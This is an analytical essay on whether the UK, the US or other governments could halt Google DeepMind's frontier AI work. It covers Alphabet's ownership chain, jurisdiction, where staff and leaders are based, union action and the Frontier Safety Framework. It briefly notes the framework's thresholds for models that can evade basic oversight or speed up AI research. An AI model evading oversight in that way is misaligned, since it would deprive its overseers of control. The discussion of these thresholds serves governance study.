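# Which government could stop Google DeepMind's frontier AI work

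## What would have to stop, and what does a government need in order to stop it?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) research organisation of Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Alphabet formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, with Google's own research group, Google Brain. Its best-known product is Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write software and handle images, sound and video. Gemini competes for the lead with models from two other American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

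It is not obvious which government could stop Google DeepMind's frontier AI work. The organisation has its headquarters in London, its owner is in California, and the Google data centres that train and run Gemini are elsewhere. DeepMind is also no longer run entirely from London. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it since, stepped down as chief executive to become chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, he had moved to Mountain View within the past year, and oversight of Gemini had moved with him. If so, a British official with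 an order for the person in charge of Gemini would have to reach him in California. Hassabis told staff that he would go on advising from the new London offices, in a message that Google published with Pichai's own (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

### The parts of frontier work

Frontier work means developing and running the most capable general-purpose models. It begins with research, in which staff devise changes to a model's design or training and test them in experiments much smaller than the final training run. This research produces mostly knowledge and code, which are easy to move.

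The next step is the training run, a computation that occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short public description of that model, covers two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of web documents, code, images, audio and video. In post-training, it learns from more selective material, such as instructions, human preferences and problems that take several steps of reasoning. The company trained Gemini 3 Pro on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs and links into large clusters called pods.

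A training run produces the model's weights, which are learned numbers stored in files. They cost a great deal to produce but very little to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

Staff use a model well before any customer does. Google DeepMind tests its models throughout training and afterwards, and specialist teams from outside the development group look for weaknesses. Existing models also help to make new ones. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was trained partly on AI-generated data. This internal use matters for a halt because outsiders are unlikely to see it.

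Finally, serving means running a finished model for other people. Google offered Gemini 3 Pro through the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, several developer tools and its cloud business. Customers send their requests over the internet to machines that run the model, so they need no special hardware and Google can cut them off centrally.

### Four kinds of stop

A government can stop some of these activities and let the rest continue. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference (running a model) as separate capacities. The paper is about a halt that governments coordinate worldwide, so many of its measures, such as inspecting chip factories, have little bearing on one company. The division still applies,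 and for Google DeepMind it is useful to distinguish four kinds of stop.

| Kind of stop | What the company would have to do | What could go on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing one training run | Halt a particular computation | Other runs, research, internal use and serving |
| Ending all frontier training | Halt every large run and start no new one | Small experiments, internal use and serving |
| Withdrawing a model from users | Close the app, the developer tools and cloud access | Internal use and the training of successors |
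| Keeping existing weights from being used at all | Account for every copy and run none of them | Training a new model from scratch |

Pausing a training run is the mildest of these, and Google has long had engineering that would make it easy to obey such an order. The trade publication DCD found that Google had trained the first Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model of 2023, across several data centres. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would not say how many, but he said the arrangement gave resilience if one site had, for example, power trouble. Google also kept duplicate copies of the model's state in memory, so that the run could resume quickly from an intact copy after a hardware failure. An order to pause would therefore do little more than delay the company's work. If an official tried to force a pause by closing one building, the run might recover in another, although Google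 designed the system to handle breakdowns, which are less severe than the permanent loss of a whole site.

An order to end all training would have to define training. If it covered only runs that start from scratch, the company could keep improving existing models by post-training them, but if it covered every adjustment to every model, it would ban a lot of harmless work. Governments that have considered this problem usually choose a threshold, an amount of computation above which a run is covered. A ban on training can also come too late. Barnett and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training matter much less and a government has to deal with inference.

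Google's experience with Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights it publishes, shows that withdrawing a model from one service doesn't end its use elsewhere or the training of new models. By early November 2025 Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after the model invented an allegation against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee. Developers could still reach the model through a programming interface, as Android Authority (2025) reported, and many of them no longer needed Google to use it. Blackburn complained to Pichai that developers had already exported the weights and used them in hundreds of other applications, so Google had contained nothing (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, 2025). She was an angry party to the dispute, but her description of how published weights work was accurate. Training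 also continued after the withdrawal. Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 the following spring under a licence that lets anyone download, alter and run it (Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*). By August 2026 Pichai put downloads of Gemma models at more than 900 million.

Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not of Gemini. Far fewer people therefore hold copies of Gemini, and keeping those copies out of use is at least conceivable. But if Google withdrew Gemini from the public, its staff could still run the weights on its own machines.

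### Making a rule and enforcing it

In law, "jurisdiction" refers to several powers, two of which matter here. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel people to comply. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert 2021) takes these definitions from the American Law Institute's standard summary of US foreign relations law, which adds jurisdiction to adjudicate, the power to apply law through courts and tribunals. A state may often make rules for what happens abroad, but it can seldom enforce them there.

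Territory is the oldest basis for making rules. A state has jurisdiction over all people, property and activities within its borders, regardless of nationality or ownership (Oxman 2007, *Jurisdiction of States*). British law can therefore govern what Google DeepMind's researchers do in London, even though the company's parent is American. A country with a Google data centre can also make rules for what happens inside it.

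Nationality is the other traditional ground. A state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are, and companies have a nationality too. States assign it differently. Many common law countries, which follow the English legal tradition, use the place where the company is incorporated, while many civil law countries, which follow the continental European one, use the place where it has its seat. For some purposes, a state may also treat a company as its national because the people or firms that control it are its nationals. Oxman is cautious about this last connection, citing the Barcelona Traction case, in which the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium bring a claim over a company incorporated in Canada, although most of the shareholders were Belgian. That case concerned a state's right to protect a company, not its right to regulate one, but it shows that ownership alone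 does not determine a company's nationality.

Control matters a good deal for Alphabet, an American parent that owns a British company. The United States has at times tried to govern the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, for instance to stop them exporting to third countries. European and Latin American governments protested, and some passed blocking statutes, which forbid their own nationals to help enforce the foreign rule. The reverse case is also unsettled. Oxman notes a controversy over how far a state may regulate a foreign company on matters unconnected with its business there, or because a separate affiliate does business there. Alphabet's London subsidiary does not by itself give Britain jurisdiction over everything Alphabet does in California.

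States also claim authority over conduct abroad that has effects at home. A government worried about a dangerous model might well use this argument, since people almost anywhere can use a model over the internet. But nearly every state could make the same argument. According to Oxman, most of the controversy concerns economic effects, and speech and information raise a similar problem because they can have effects in many countries at once.

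Enforcement is much more closely tied to territory. A government may not send its agents into another state to arrest people, seize property or perform any other official act without that state's consent. So neither Britain nor the United States could send inspectors into a data centre in the other country to switch off the chips.

This protects the company less than it may seem to, because a government can punish it within the government's own territory for what it does abroad. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a handbook for judges, counts punishing disobedience as enforcement, along with compelling obedience. A government might forbid something in a foreign data centre and then fine the company's local subsidiary, seize its local property or prosecute managers who are in the country. Whether that works depends on how much the company has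 in the country and how much it minds losing it.

### Four tests

A government that wants to stop frontier work first needs legal authority. Even if the state as a whole may regulate the conduct, the particular minister, agency or president must hold a power under domestic law, and the wording of that power must cover the case. Ryngaert explains that American courts also read a federal statute as applying only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated that it reaches further. Senator Blackburn told Google in a letter to shut its models down "completely until you can control them", but a letter from one senator is not legally binding. Such pressure can still change what a company does, so it counts as a lever, meaning any legal or informal way to make the company stop, but not as a halt order, meaning a government instruction that binds in law.

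The order must also cover the activity the government wants to stop. A power over products on sale may be enough to withdraw a model but useless against a training run. A power over a building applies to the people and machines in that building. Barnett and colleagues regard chips as the main point of intervention. They see no technological obstacle to restricting work at the data centre, but in their assessment, controls built into the chips, which officials might operate remotely, still lack working prototypes. Their ratings suggest that, for now, a government forcing an unwilling company to stop would need access to the relevant data centres, or to people who could instruct those who run them.

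The government also has to be able to act within days, because Google DeepMind's models change while officials deliberate. *Model cards*, the company's public list, has cards dated 21 July 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 13 August for 3.7 Flash, 2 September for 3.8 Flash and 13 October for Gemini 4 Argon. A new name doesn't necessarily mean a new training run from scratch, but by the end of a six-month procedure, the company would have replaced the model in question. A run that was under way at the start might also have finished, and the government would then have to control the finished weights, which is much harder than pausing a run.

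Governments can act quickly when they already have a suitable power. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within a day Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, Americans included, to be sure of complying (Siddiqui, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, 2026). The order concerned access to the models, and an order to stop a training run would have needed different terms.

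The last test is whether the company can carry on elsewhere. Google can easily copy weights abroad over a network, and research can continue wherever there are researchers. People can move too, though more slowly. Kavukcuoglu's transfer to Mountain View, an ordinary company decision that no government had asked for, took the oversight of Gemini out of London. Data centres are much harder to move. A government that closes the sites on its own soil has to consider how much spare capacity Google has abroad, and whether its law also forbids the company to use that capacity. If it does, the government still needs leverage over the company at home, because its officials cannot inspect the foreign sites.

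## Who owns Google DeepMind, and who inside it can order a stop?

Google DeepMind is an organisation spread over several Alphabet companies and has no legal existence of its own, so a government would have to address a halt order to one or more of those companies, or to the people who run them. DeepMind Technologies Limited owns very little of what frontier work needs, although it looks like the obvious choice because it is British and carries the name.

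### The chain of ownership

DeepMind Technologies Limited is a private company with a registered office in London. It was founded on 23 September 2010, according to its entry in Britain's official company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Its annual accounts for 2024, the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, identify its parent companies.

| Company | Country | Position in the chain |
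|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Inc. | United States | Ultimate parent and controlling party |
| Google LLC | United States | Intermediate parent, which has promised financial support |
| DeepMind Holdings Limited | United Kingdom | Immediate parent and sole shareholder |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | United Kingdom | Sells research and development to the rest of the group |

There may be further companies between Google LLC and DeepMind Holdings that the accounts would not have to list. DeepMind Technologies, at the bottom of the chain, has issued a single share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny. That share carries the only vote, so whoever controls it can choose the directors.

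Control of Alphabet depends on its three classes of share. Class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten, and class C shares none. The public can buy only classes A and C. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the class B shares. According to Alphabet's filings, the two have for years held just over half the votes between them, although they own a far smaller part of the company's value. Other shareholders therefore could not outvote them to stop frontier work. The founders' power is indirect, because shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive, who gives the orders.

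### From the 2014 purchase to the 2023 merger

DeepMind's founders tried twice to give some of this control to others. When Google bought the laboratory in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to the founders' request for an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never published the members' names or any of the board's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board ever had the power to stop anything.

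The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One of their ideas was to use a legal form that non-profit organisations use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021. If the talks had succeeded, a British body might now have a legal right to refuse Alphabet's instructions, and the British government could deal with it directly.

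In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, under Hassabis. The merger changed the management but not the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, whose directors called it an "internal alignment of priorities" that "had no impact on the operations of the company". This is good evidence that Google DeepMind and DeepMind Technologies Limited are different things.

### What the British company has

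The accounts for 2024, which the directors approved in July 2025, describe a contractor with one customer, the Alphabet group.

| DeepMind Technologies Limited | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover, all from other group companies | £1,527 million | £1,325 million |
| Administration expenses | £1,391 million | £1,114 million |
| Staff and related costs, included in those expenses | £826 million | £1,012 million |
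| Profit after tax | £113 million | £174 million |
| Tangible fixed assets | £284,000 | £176,000 |
| Energy use | 6.7 million kWh | 7.4 million kWh |

Other Alphabet companies pay DeepMind Technologies for research at cost plus a margin. Its turnover of more than a billion pounds therefore reflects how much the group spends on research through the company, and is not evidence that the company could run a business without Google. The directors relied on Google LLC's written promise of support when they judged that the company could pay its debts for the next year.

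The company's equipment has a book value of only £176,000, all of it in furniture and fittings. Its computers originally cost £709,000, and the company had already written their value down to zero. Even if they were all new, £709,000 worth of computers would be far too little for frontier training.

The company's energy use also suggests that it did not run a large AI data centre. It used 7.4 million kWh in 2024, including heating for leased offices, which is an average of about 840 kilowatts. A large AI data centre draws hundreds of megawatts. The company had no branches outside the United Kingdom, so it was not running a data centre abroad under its own name. Any large computers its researchers used belonged to somebody else.

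The British company's non-staff expenses, which fell from about £564 million in 2023 to about £102 million in 2024, might include some charges for that computing. The directors attributed the fall in total expenses to lower charges from other group companies but gave no breakdown. If the earlier charges included computing, the British company was paying to use machines that another company owned.

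Most of the company's assets are money that others owe it. At the end of 2024 it had total assets of £687 million, including £459 million due from other Alphabet companies and £212 million in VAT and corporation tax due from the tax authorities. Its spare cash goes into a pool that the group manages.

### Who employs the staff, and who owns the models

Legally, the researchers do not work for DeepMind Technologies either. Its workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies", a phrase that also appears in DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on Alphabet's website. Those companies pay the staff and charge the cost to DeepMind Technologies, and this charge accounts for the £1,012 million in the table.

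Neither document names the employer. Google's main British subsidiary, Google UK Limited, is a plausible guess, though some staff may have contracts with other companies. The employer's nationality would matter to anyone drafting an order, because a British employer would be another company that a minister could also order to stop, while an American one would be instructing the staff from abroad.

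Ownership of the models is harder to establish. The only intangible asset in DeepMind Technologies' accounts is £1.2 million of goodwill, the premium a buyer pays for a business over the value of its identifiable assets. The accounts list no models, patents or software, but this is limited evidence that the company doesn't own any. It records research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, so a valuable invention it owns may never appear on its balance sheet. It has been the named applicant on many patents.

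DeepMind Technologies records its income on the basis that its customer benefits from the research as the work is done. That fits an arrangement in which another Alphabet company owns the results, which is common when a multinational buys research from a subsidiary. This isn't proof, because the contracts are private and one company can own a patent while another holds a licence to use it. No public evidence shows that the British company owns Gemini's weights. Even if it did own them, Google would still have the copies on its own machines, and a change of legal owner would not switch them off.

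### Who can give the order

DeepMind Technologies had two directors in 2024, Kenneth H. Yi and Valentine A. Bohan. Neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu was on its board. Neither director appears to live in Britain. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, an unofficial copy of the register, lists one in Ireland and the other in the United States. The directors leave everyday decisions to managers, who report on research collaborations and compliance to Alphabet's board. The directors then receive the same information. They have legal duties to the company, and a minister could write to them, but people elsewhere in the Alphabet group decide what Gemini's developers do next.

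Those people answer to Pichai. Hassabis also reported to him as DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, while Kavukcuoglu continued to report to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer. *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (Reuters, 2025) quoted the memo about the appointment. Since August 2026 Kavukcuoglu has reported only to Pichai.

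Kavukcuoglu has authority over most of the work a halt would affect. In messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis put him in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. He can presumably pause a training run or hold back a release, and Pichai can overrule him. Hassabis is Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, but neither message gives him a veto. Google DeepMind isn't a company, so its chair doesn't lead a board with legal powers over management, as a company's chair would.

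Pichai would have strong commercial reasons to resist a stop. Nolan reported that when he announced the change, Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months behind its June target and senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news. Jeff Dean, who was leaving as Google's chief scientist to start a new company, told the New York Times that working outside a public company gave his team room for decisions that might not be in its purest financial interest. He was explaining his own departure and did not mention a pause, but he had spent 27 years at Google, and his remark suggests that insiders would see an expensive voluntary halt as hard for a public company to choose.

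### What the Frontier Safety Framework allows

Google has a written procedure for holding back a dangerous model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does about them. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that it was still the newest version in late September.

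The framework's five main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. Three concern people misusing a model to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber attacks or manipulate others on a large scale. The other two concern models that greatly accelerate AI research or can replace a whole team of Google's AI researchers. Version 3.1 added two lower thresholds, one for weapons and one for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough to threaten human control.

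Google tests each new frontier model against these thresholds before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches one, staff design safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only once "the appropriate governance function" approves. For the thresholds on AI research and evading oversight, Google also requires this approval before high-risk internal uses, such as having the model automate AI research.

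This procedure can keep a model from the public, but it has much less to do with training. Google states that "further development" does not require approved safeguards, even at a critical level. It does require adequate security to protect the weights against theft and tampering. The framework recommends a security level for each critical threshold, but Google may decide that lower security is enough, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google monitors models during development, but the full assessment is not due until the first outside release, after the training run has ended.

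In the autumn of 2026 Google delayed a release for safety reasons without a government order, but it continued development. On 30 September it announced that it would restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, and not release it to the public for the time being (AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Two months later Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones, was accelerating Google's work, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

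That remark comes close to one of the framework's critical levels, which a model reaches when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google would have to judge whether "accelerating" meant substantially faster. Even if it decided that a model had reached that level, the framework would call for tighter security, a safety case and approval of certain uses, and training could continue.

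It is also unclear who would make the judgement. Version 3.1's one short paragraph on the company's governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate problems, but names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, praises much of the new version but says readers cannot learn who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly says that the frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, "sometimes lack" clear decision authority.

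Google used to be a little more specific. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve plans for dealing with a model near a threshold: DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the wording, which joined the three with "and/or", so even then an outsider could not tell whose approval was necessary. OpenAI is clearer on this point. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies, records that a committee of OpenAI's board may reverse a decision or require a different course.

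The councils may well still exist, and Google could have a working chain of command that it doesn't publish. But a government official who wanted to know whether Google had considered a stop, and who at the company had refused it, would have to ask Google. The company says only that it will "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google decides when that condition is met, and it can rewrite the framework, which it reviews at least once a year.

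### What Hassabis has said about pausing

Hassabis began talking about a pause earlier than most heads of AI companies. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he imagined that developers might pause work on improving performance as systems neared general intelligence, so that scientists could analyse them in detail. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He did not sign that spring's open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months.

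When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country also stopped, he said he thought so. An order from one government to one company would not meet that condition, and neither would an agreement among American laboratories that left out the Chinese ones. His answer suggests that he might welcome a coordinated halt, but it gives no reason to expect that he would stop Gemini alone.

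It also matters less than it would have a year ago. In August 2026 Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that the next steps had to be right. By his earlier account, this is about the time to consider a pause. But in the same message he announced that he was handing over daily operations, and Pichai wrote to the same staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". Neither man mentioned pausing. If Hassabis now wanted a pause, he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

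### What a minister would gain from the British company

Suppose a British minister gained complete control of DeepMind Technologies Limited, leaving aside whether any statute would allow it. The minister could replace both directors, stop the company from selling research to the rest of the group, and read its records and contracts. The contracts would answer some questions about who owns what. If the company still holds important patents, the minister could also refuse to license them, which might lead to a long dispute. These powers would be a real nuisance to Alphabet.

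They would not stop Gemini. The minister would have furniture, old computers and a large claim on Alphabet for unpaid bills, but no data centre. The company's only customers could cancel their contracts and buy the same research from another Alphabet subsidiary. Its researchers, who already work for other Alphabet companies, could carry on under a new contract. Kavukcuoglu would still report to Pichai, and neither would need the British company's permission to start a training run in the United States.

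A company whose accounts list £176,000 of furniture can still be the legal home of important work, because multinationals divide their business among subsidiaries partly for tax and administrative reasons. The researchers are in London and subject to British law, whichever company employs them. A minister who wanted to interrupt their work would therefore find a power binding every company involved in AI research in Britain more useful than ownership of the company with DeepMind's name.

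## How much of the work depends on London?

A British power over everyone doing AI research in the country would cover a large share of Google DeepMind's staff, but few of the people who now run Gemini. Losing the London office would hurt the company, probably for months, but frontier work would continue in California, where Google already has Gemini's leaders and a second large group of researchers.

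### Where the staff are

The two main sites are London, where DeepMind began, and Mountain View, the former home of Google Brain. Smaller groups work in New York, San Francisco, Montreal and other North American cities, in Paris and Zurich, and in Bengaluru, Tokyo and Singapore. Google does not publish a headcount for any of these offices, and the available figures measure different things.

| Group | People | Kind of figure |
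|---|---|---|
| All Google UK staff, in DeepMind or not | 7,029 in 2024 | Official, from filed accounts |
| Google DeepMind worldwide | About 6,000 | Press estimates from 2025 |
| Google DeepMind in Britain | About 2,000 | Press estimates from 2025 |
| London staff whom two unions want to represent | 1,000 to 1,200 | Estimates by the unions and reporters, 2026 |
| Mountain View and each smaller office | Unknown | No reliable public figure |

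City AM's *Google Deepmind*, a page that collects the newspaper's coverage, gives the official figure, which is down from 7,422. The official figure includes people who sell advertising or work on other Google products.

The unions want to represent roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. The whole London office must be larger, since it would also include people in other roles. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes a "1,200 person office".

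The £1,012 million in staff costs in DeepMind's 2024 accounts also suggests a headcount above 1,200. With 1,200 people, the average would be more than £840,000 each, which seems too high even with Google shares included, while with 2,000 it would be about £500,000. If the press estimates are right, about a third of Google DeepMind's staff work in Britain.

### Who leads Gemini, and from where

Kavukcuoglu has left London and runs Gemini from Mountain View. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important effort on AI coding, has also moved to California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report. After the 2023 merger, researchers kept working on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. The 2026 moves brought many of Gemini's leaders together. Sergey Brin is also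 closely involved. He said in June that he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, while Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver.

Google's August announcements do not name the heads of pre-training, post-training or infrastructure, but the company's first technical report on Gemini, from December 2023, listed leaders by role. Borgeaud was a co-lead for text, and by late 2025 he was a lead for Gemini 3's pre-training. David Silver, another London researcher, led fine-tuning, which is part of what Google now calls post-training. He left in 2026 to found his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Several people from both merged laboratories shared the lead on infrastructure. In December 2025 Google put Amin Vahdat, an executive in California, in charge of AI infrastructure across the company. It is not clear from public evidence who leads post-training now, or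 from which office.

The contributor lists in Gemini's technical reports don't show how much of the work is done in London. The list for Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 names but does not give their offices, and a contributor may have spent years on the project or a few weeks. The lists also go out of date. The 2023 report named Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals as overall technical leads, but *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both left on the day Google announced Kavukcuoglu's promotion. Noam Shazeer, another co-lead, had gone to OpenAI in June.

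Google denies that power is moving to Mountain View. A spokesperson said that much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy, but three DeepMind engineers said the opposite (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Soon afterwards, two people told Reuters that some teams were moving out of DeepMind and into the rest of Google (The Business Times, *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, 2026). In November, Google announced a plan to buy another building in King's Cross (Alessi, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*, 2026). The plan is good evidence that Google expects to employ many people in London for years, but much weaker evidence about where executives decide what Gemini's developers do.

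### If London stopped tomorrow

If every London employee stopped work tomorrow and Google could not get them back, the effect would probably differ across the four main kinds of work. Any estimate is partly guesswork, because outsiders don't know exactly who does what.

| Work | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Serving existing Gemini models | Carries on |
| A training run already under way | Carries on, with more risk of delay if something breaks |
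| Building and testing the next model | Slows, probably by months |
| Projects whose whole team is in London | Ends until Google builds a new team |

If work in London stopped, users might notice nothing at first. Google runs its services from data centres with operations staff in many places, so the Gemini app is unlikely to depend on one office. A training run also needs few people compared with the research that precedes it. Problems would start when a run failed for a reason that only people in London understood, or when the next model needed a component whose developers had all stopped work.

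Stopping work at DeepMind's London office would be most likely to end the projects based only there, many of which may not be frontier work. The office developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and has done much of DeepMind's research on AI safety. A government that stopped the office's work because it feared advanced AI might therefore end some scientific and safety projects while Gemini's development continued in California.

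The case that London is hard to replace rests mainly on unwritten knowledge. People who have trained large models know which experiments failed and which warning signs matter, and a new engineer cannot learn all of this from the code. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that the technology changes so quickly that new recruits might be out of date by the time they were trained. These employees support the union and have a reason to stress their own importance, but Google's behaviour partly supports their claim. One engineer told Nolan that the company has paid large retention bonuses, and the British company's directors list the group's possible failure to keep talented staff among the main risks to the business. Such engineers are also expensive to hire, and City AM found that Anthropic has offered some in London as much as £630,000 a year.

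But Google has spent three years making London less separate from the rest of the company. Its engineers share code and reach the same computers over a network, so staff in California would not have to recover the work from machines in London. Google also had two teams that could build large models before the merger. Google Brain researchers helped to build the language model PaLM, while DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla. The duplication that frustrated managers after 2023 would be useful if one site closed, although Google may have removed some of it since. AI systems can also do some of the work of the people Google would lose. Kavukcuoglu said these systems are accelerating Google's work, but he did not indicate how many researchers they could replace.

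The departures of 2026 give some idea of how well Google copes with losing staff. Besides Gemini's technical leads, it lost John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, London researchers who had worked on AlphaFold and who joined Anthropic. Google still published the model card for Gemini 4 Argon in October, ten weeks after Dean and Vinyals left. This is only modest evidence, because Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before they went, and losing a few leaders is very different from losing a third of the staff. Delays also have other causes, and engineers blamed those of Gemini 3.5 Pro on the company's neglect of coding. If losing London delayed Google by six months, it would be a serious setback in the race with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google would still be developing frontier models.

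### What the staff could refuse to do

London's researchers could also stop work without an order from a minister. Some have already refused individually. Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In April 2026 Google announced an agreement that let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks, and the next day she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

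Her resignation did not end the contracts and had no visible effect on Gemini, but it helped to change how Google treats its staff. It drew attention to a clause in DeepMind's employment agreements that barred staff from criticising the company for life. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new staff. Steinhorn found that by December Google was also considering changes to the older contracts.

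Collective refusal would be a bigger threat. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's British staff. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the unions' letter had gone to Google UK, which suggests that Google UK employs those staff. Google declined the request but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the unions then had to allow 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend, before they could ask the state to require recognition.

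The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such disputes. It must now determine whether they have enough support for a ballot, which organisers expect in the coming months. If a majority of those voting backed the unions, Google would have a legal duty to bargain. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a third union, Prospect, will be able to recruit in Google's British offices under a new law on workplace access.

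Even if the unions win recognition, they may not gain a say over Gemini. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* sets out their demands for an independent ethics body and a right for staff to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google describes the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The law largely supports Google's position, because compulsory recognition covers only those three subjects unless the employer agrees to more.

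The union could call a strike without being recognised. JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reports that organisers have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would temporarily stop work on products such as Gemini. Before an official strike, a British union must ballot its members and give the employer ten days' notice. The law protects strikers only in a dispute with their employer over matters such as pay, conditions or duties, and Google could argue that a strike against a Pentagon contract was political. Liguori believes AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but she told Steinhorn that a strike was not close.

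The organisers mainly want to keep their work out of weapons and surveillance, and they have not asked Google to stop developing frontier models. If Google gave up the military contracts, most of them would presumably go back to work on Gemini. A minister who wanted a halt could not rely on the organisers, though staff who already distrusted the company might be more willing to obey a government order or to report Google for evading one.

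### How quickly people could move

Google could try to get around a British order by moving its researchers out of Britain, but moving a large group would be slow. Even a senior executive's move may take a while. In June 2025, Reuters reported the plan for Kavukcuoglu's transfer, and The Straits Times dates the move itself to 2026. Nobody was forcing him to hurry, but a gap of at least six months is long compared with the weeks between some of Google's recent model releases.

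Most people who aren't US citizens or residents would need a visa. The L-1, the usual visa for transfers within a company, is open to managers and people with specialised knowledge who have worked for the group abroad for at least a year. Large employers can use a faster procedure, but each applicant still normally needs a consular interview, and hundreds of applications at once would take time. US limits on sharing technology with foreign staff might cause further problems. Paris is closer than California. An Italian such as Liguori could start work there at once, but a British colleague would need a permit.

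Notice periods and non-compete terms would be less of an obstacle. Senior staff in Britain often have to give about three months' notice, and DeepMind has reportedly used non-compete terms of up to a year to keep some of them from joining rivals. These terms apply to people who leave Google, so they do not prevent the company from transferring an employee to another office, and Google can waive them.

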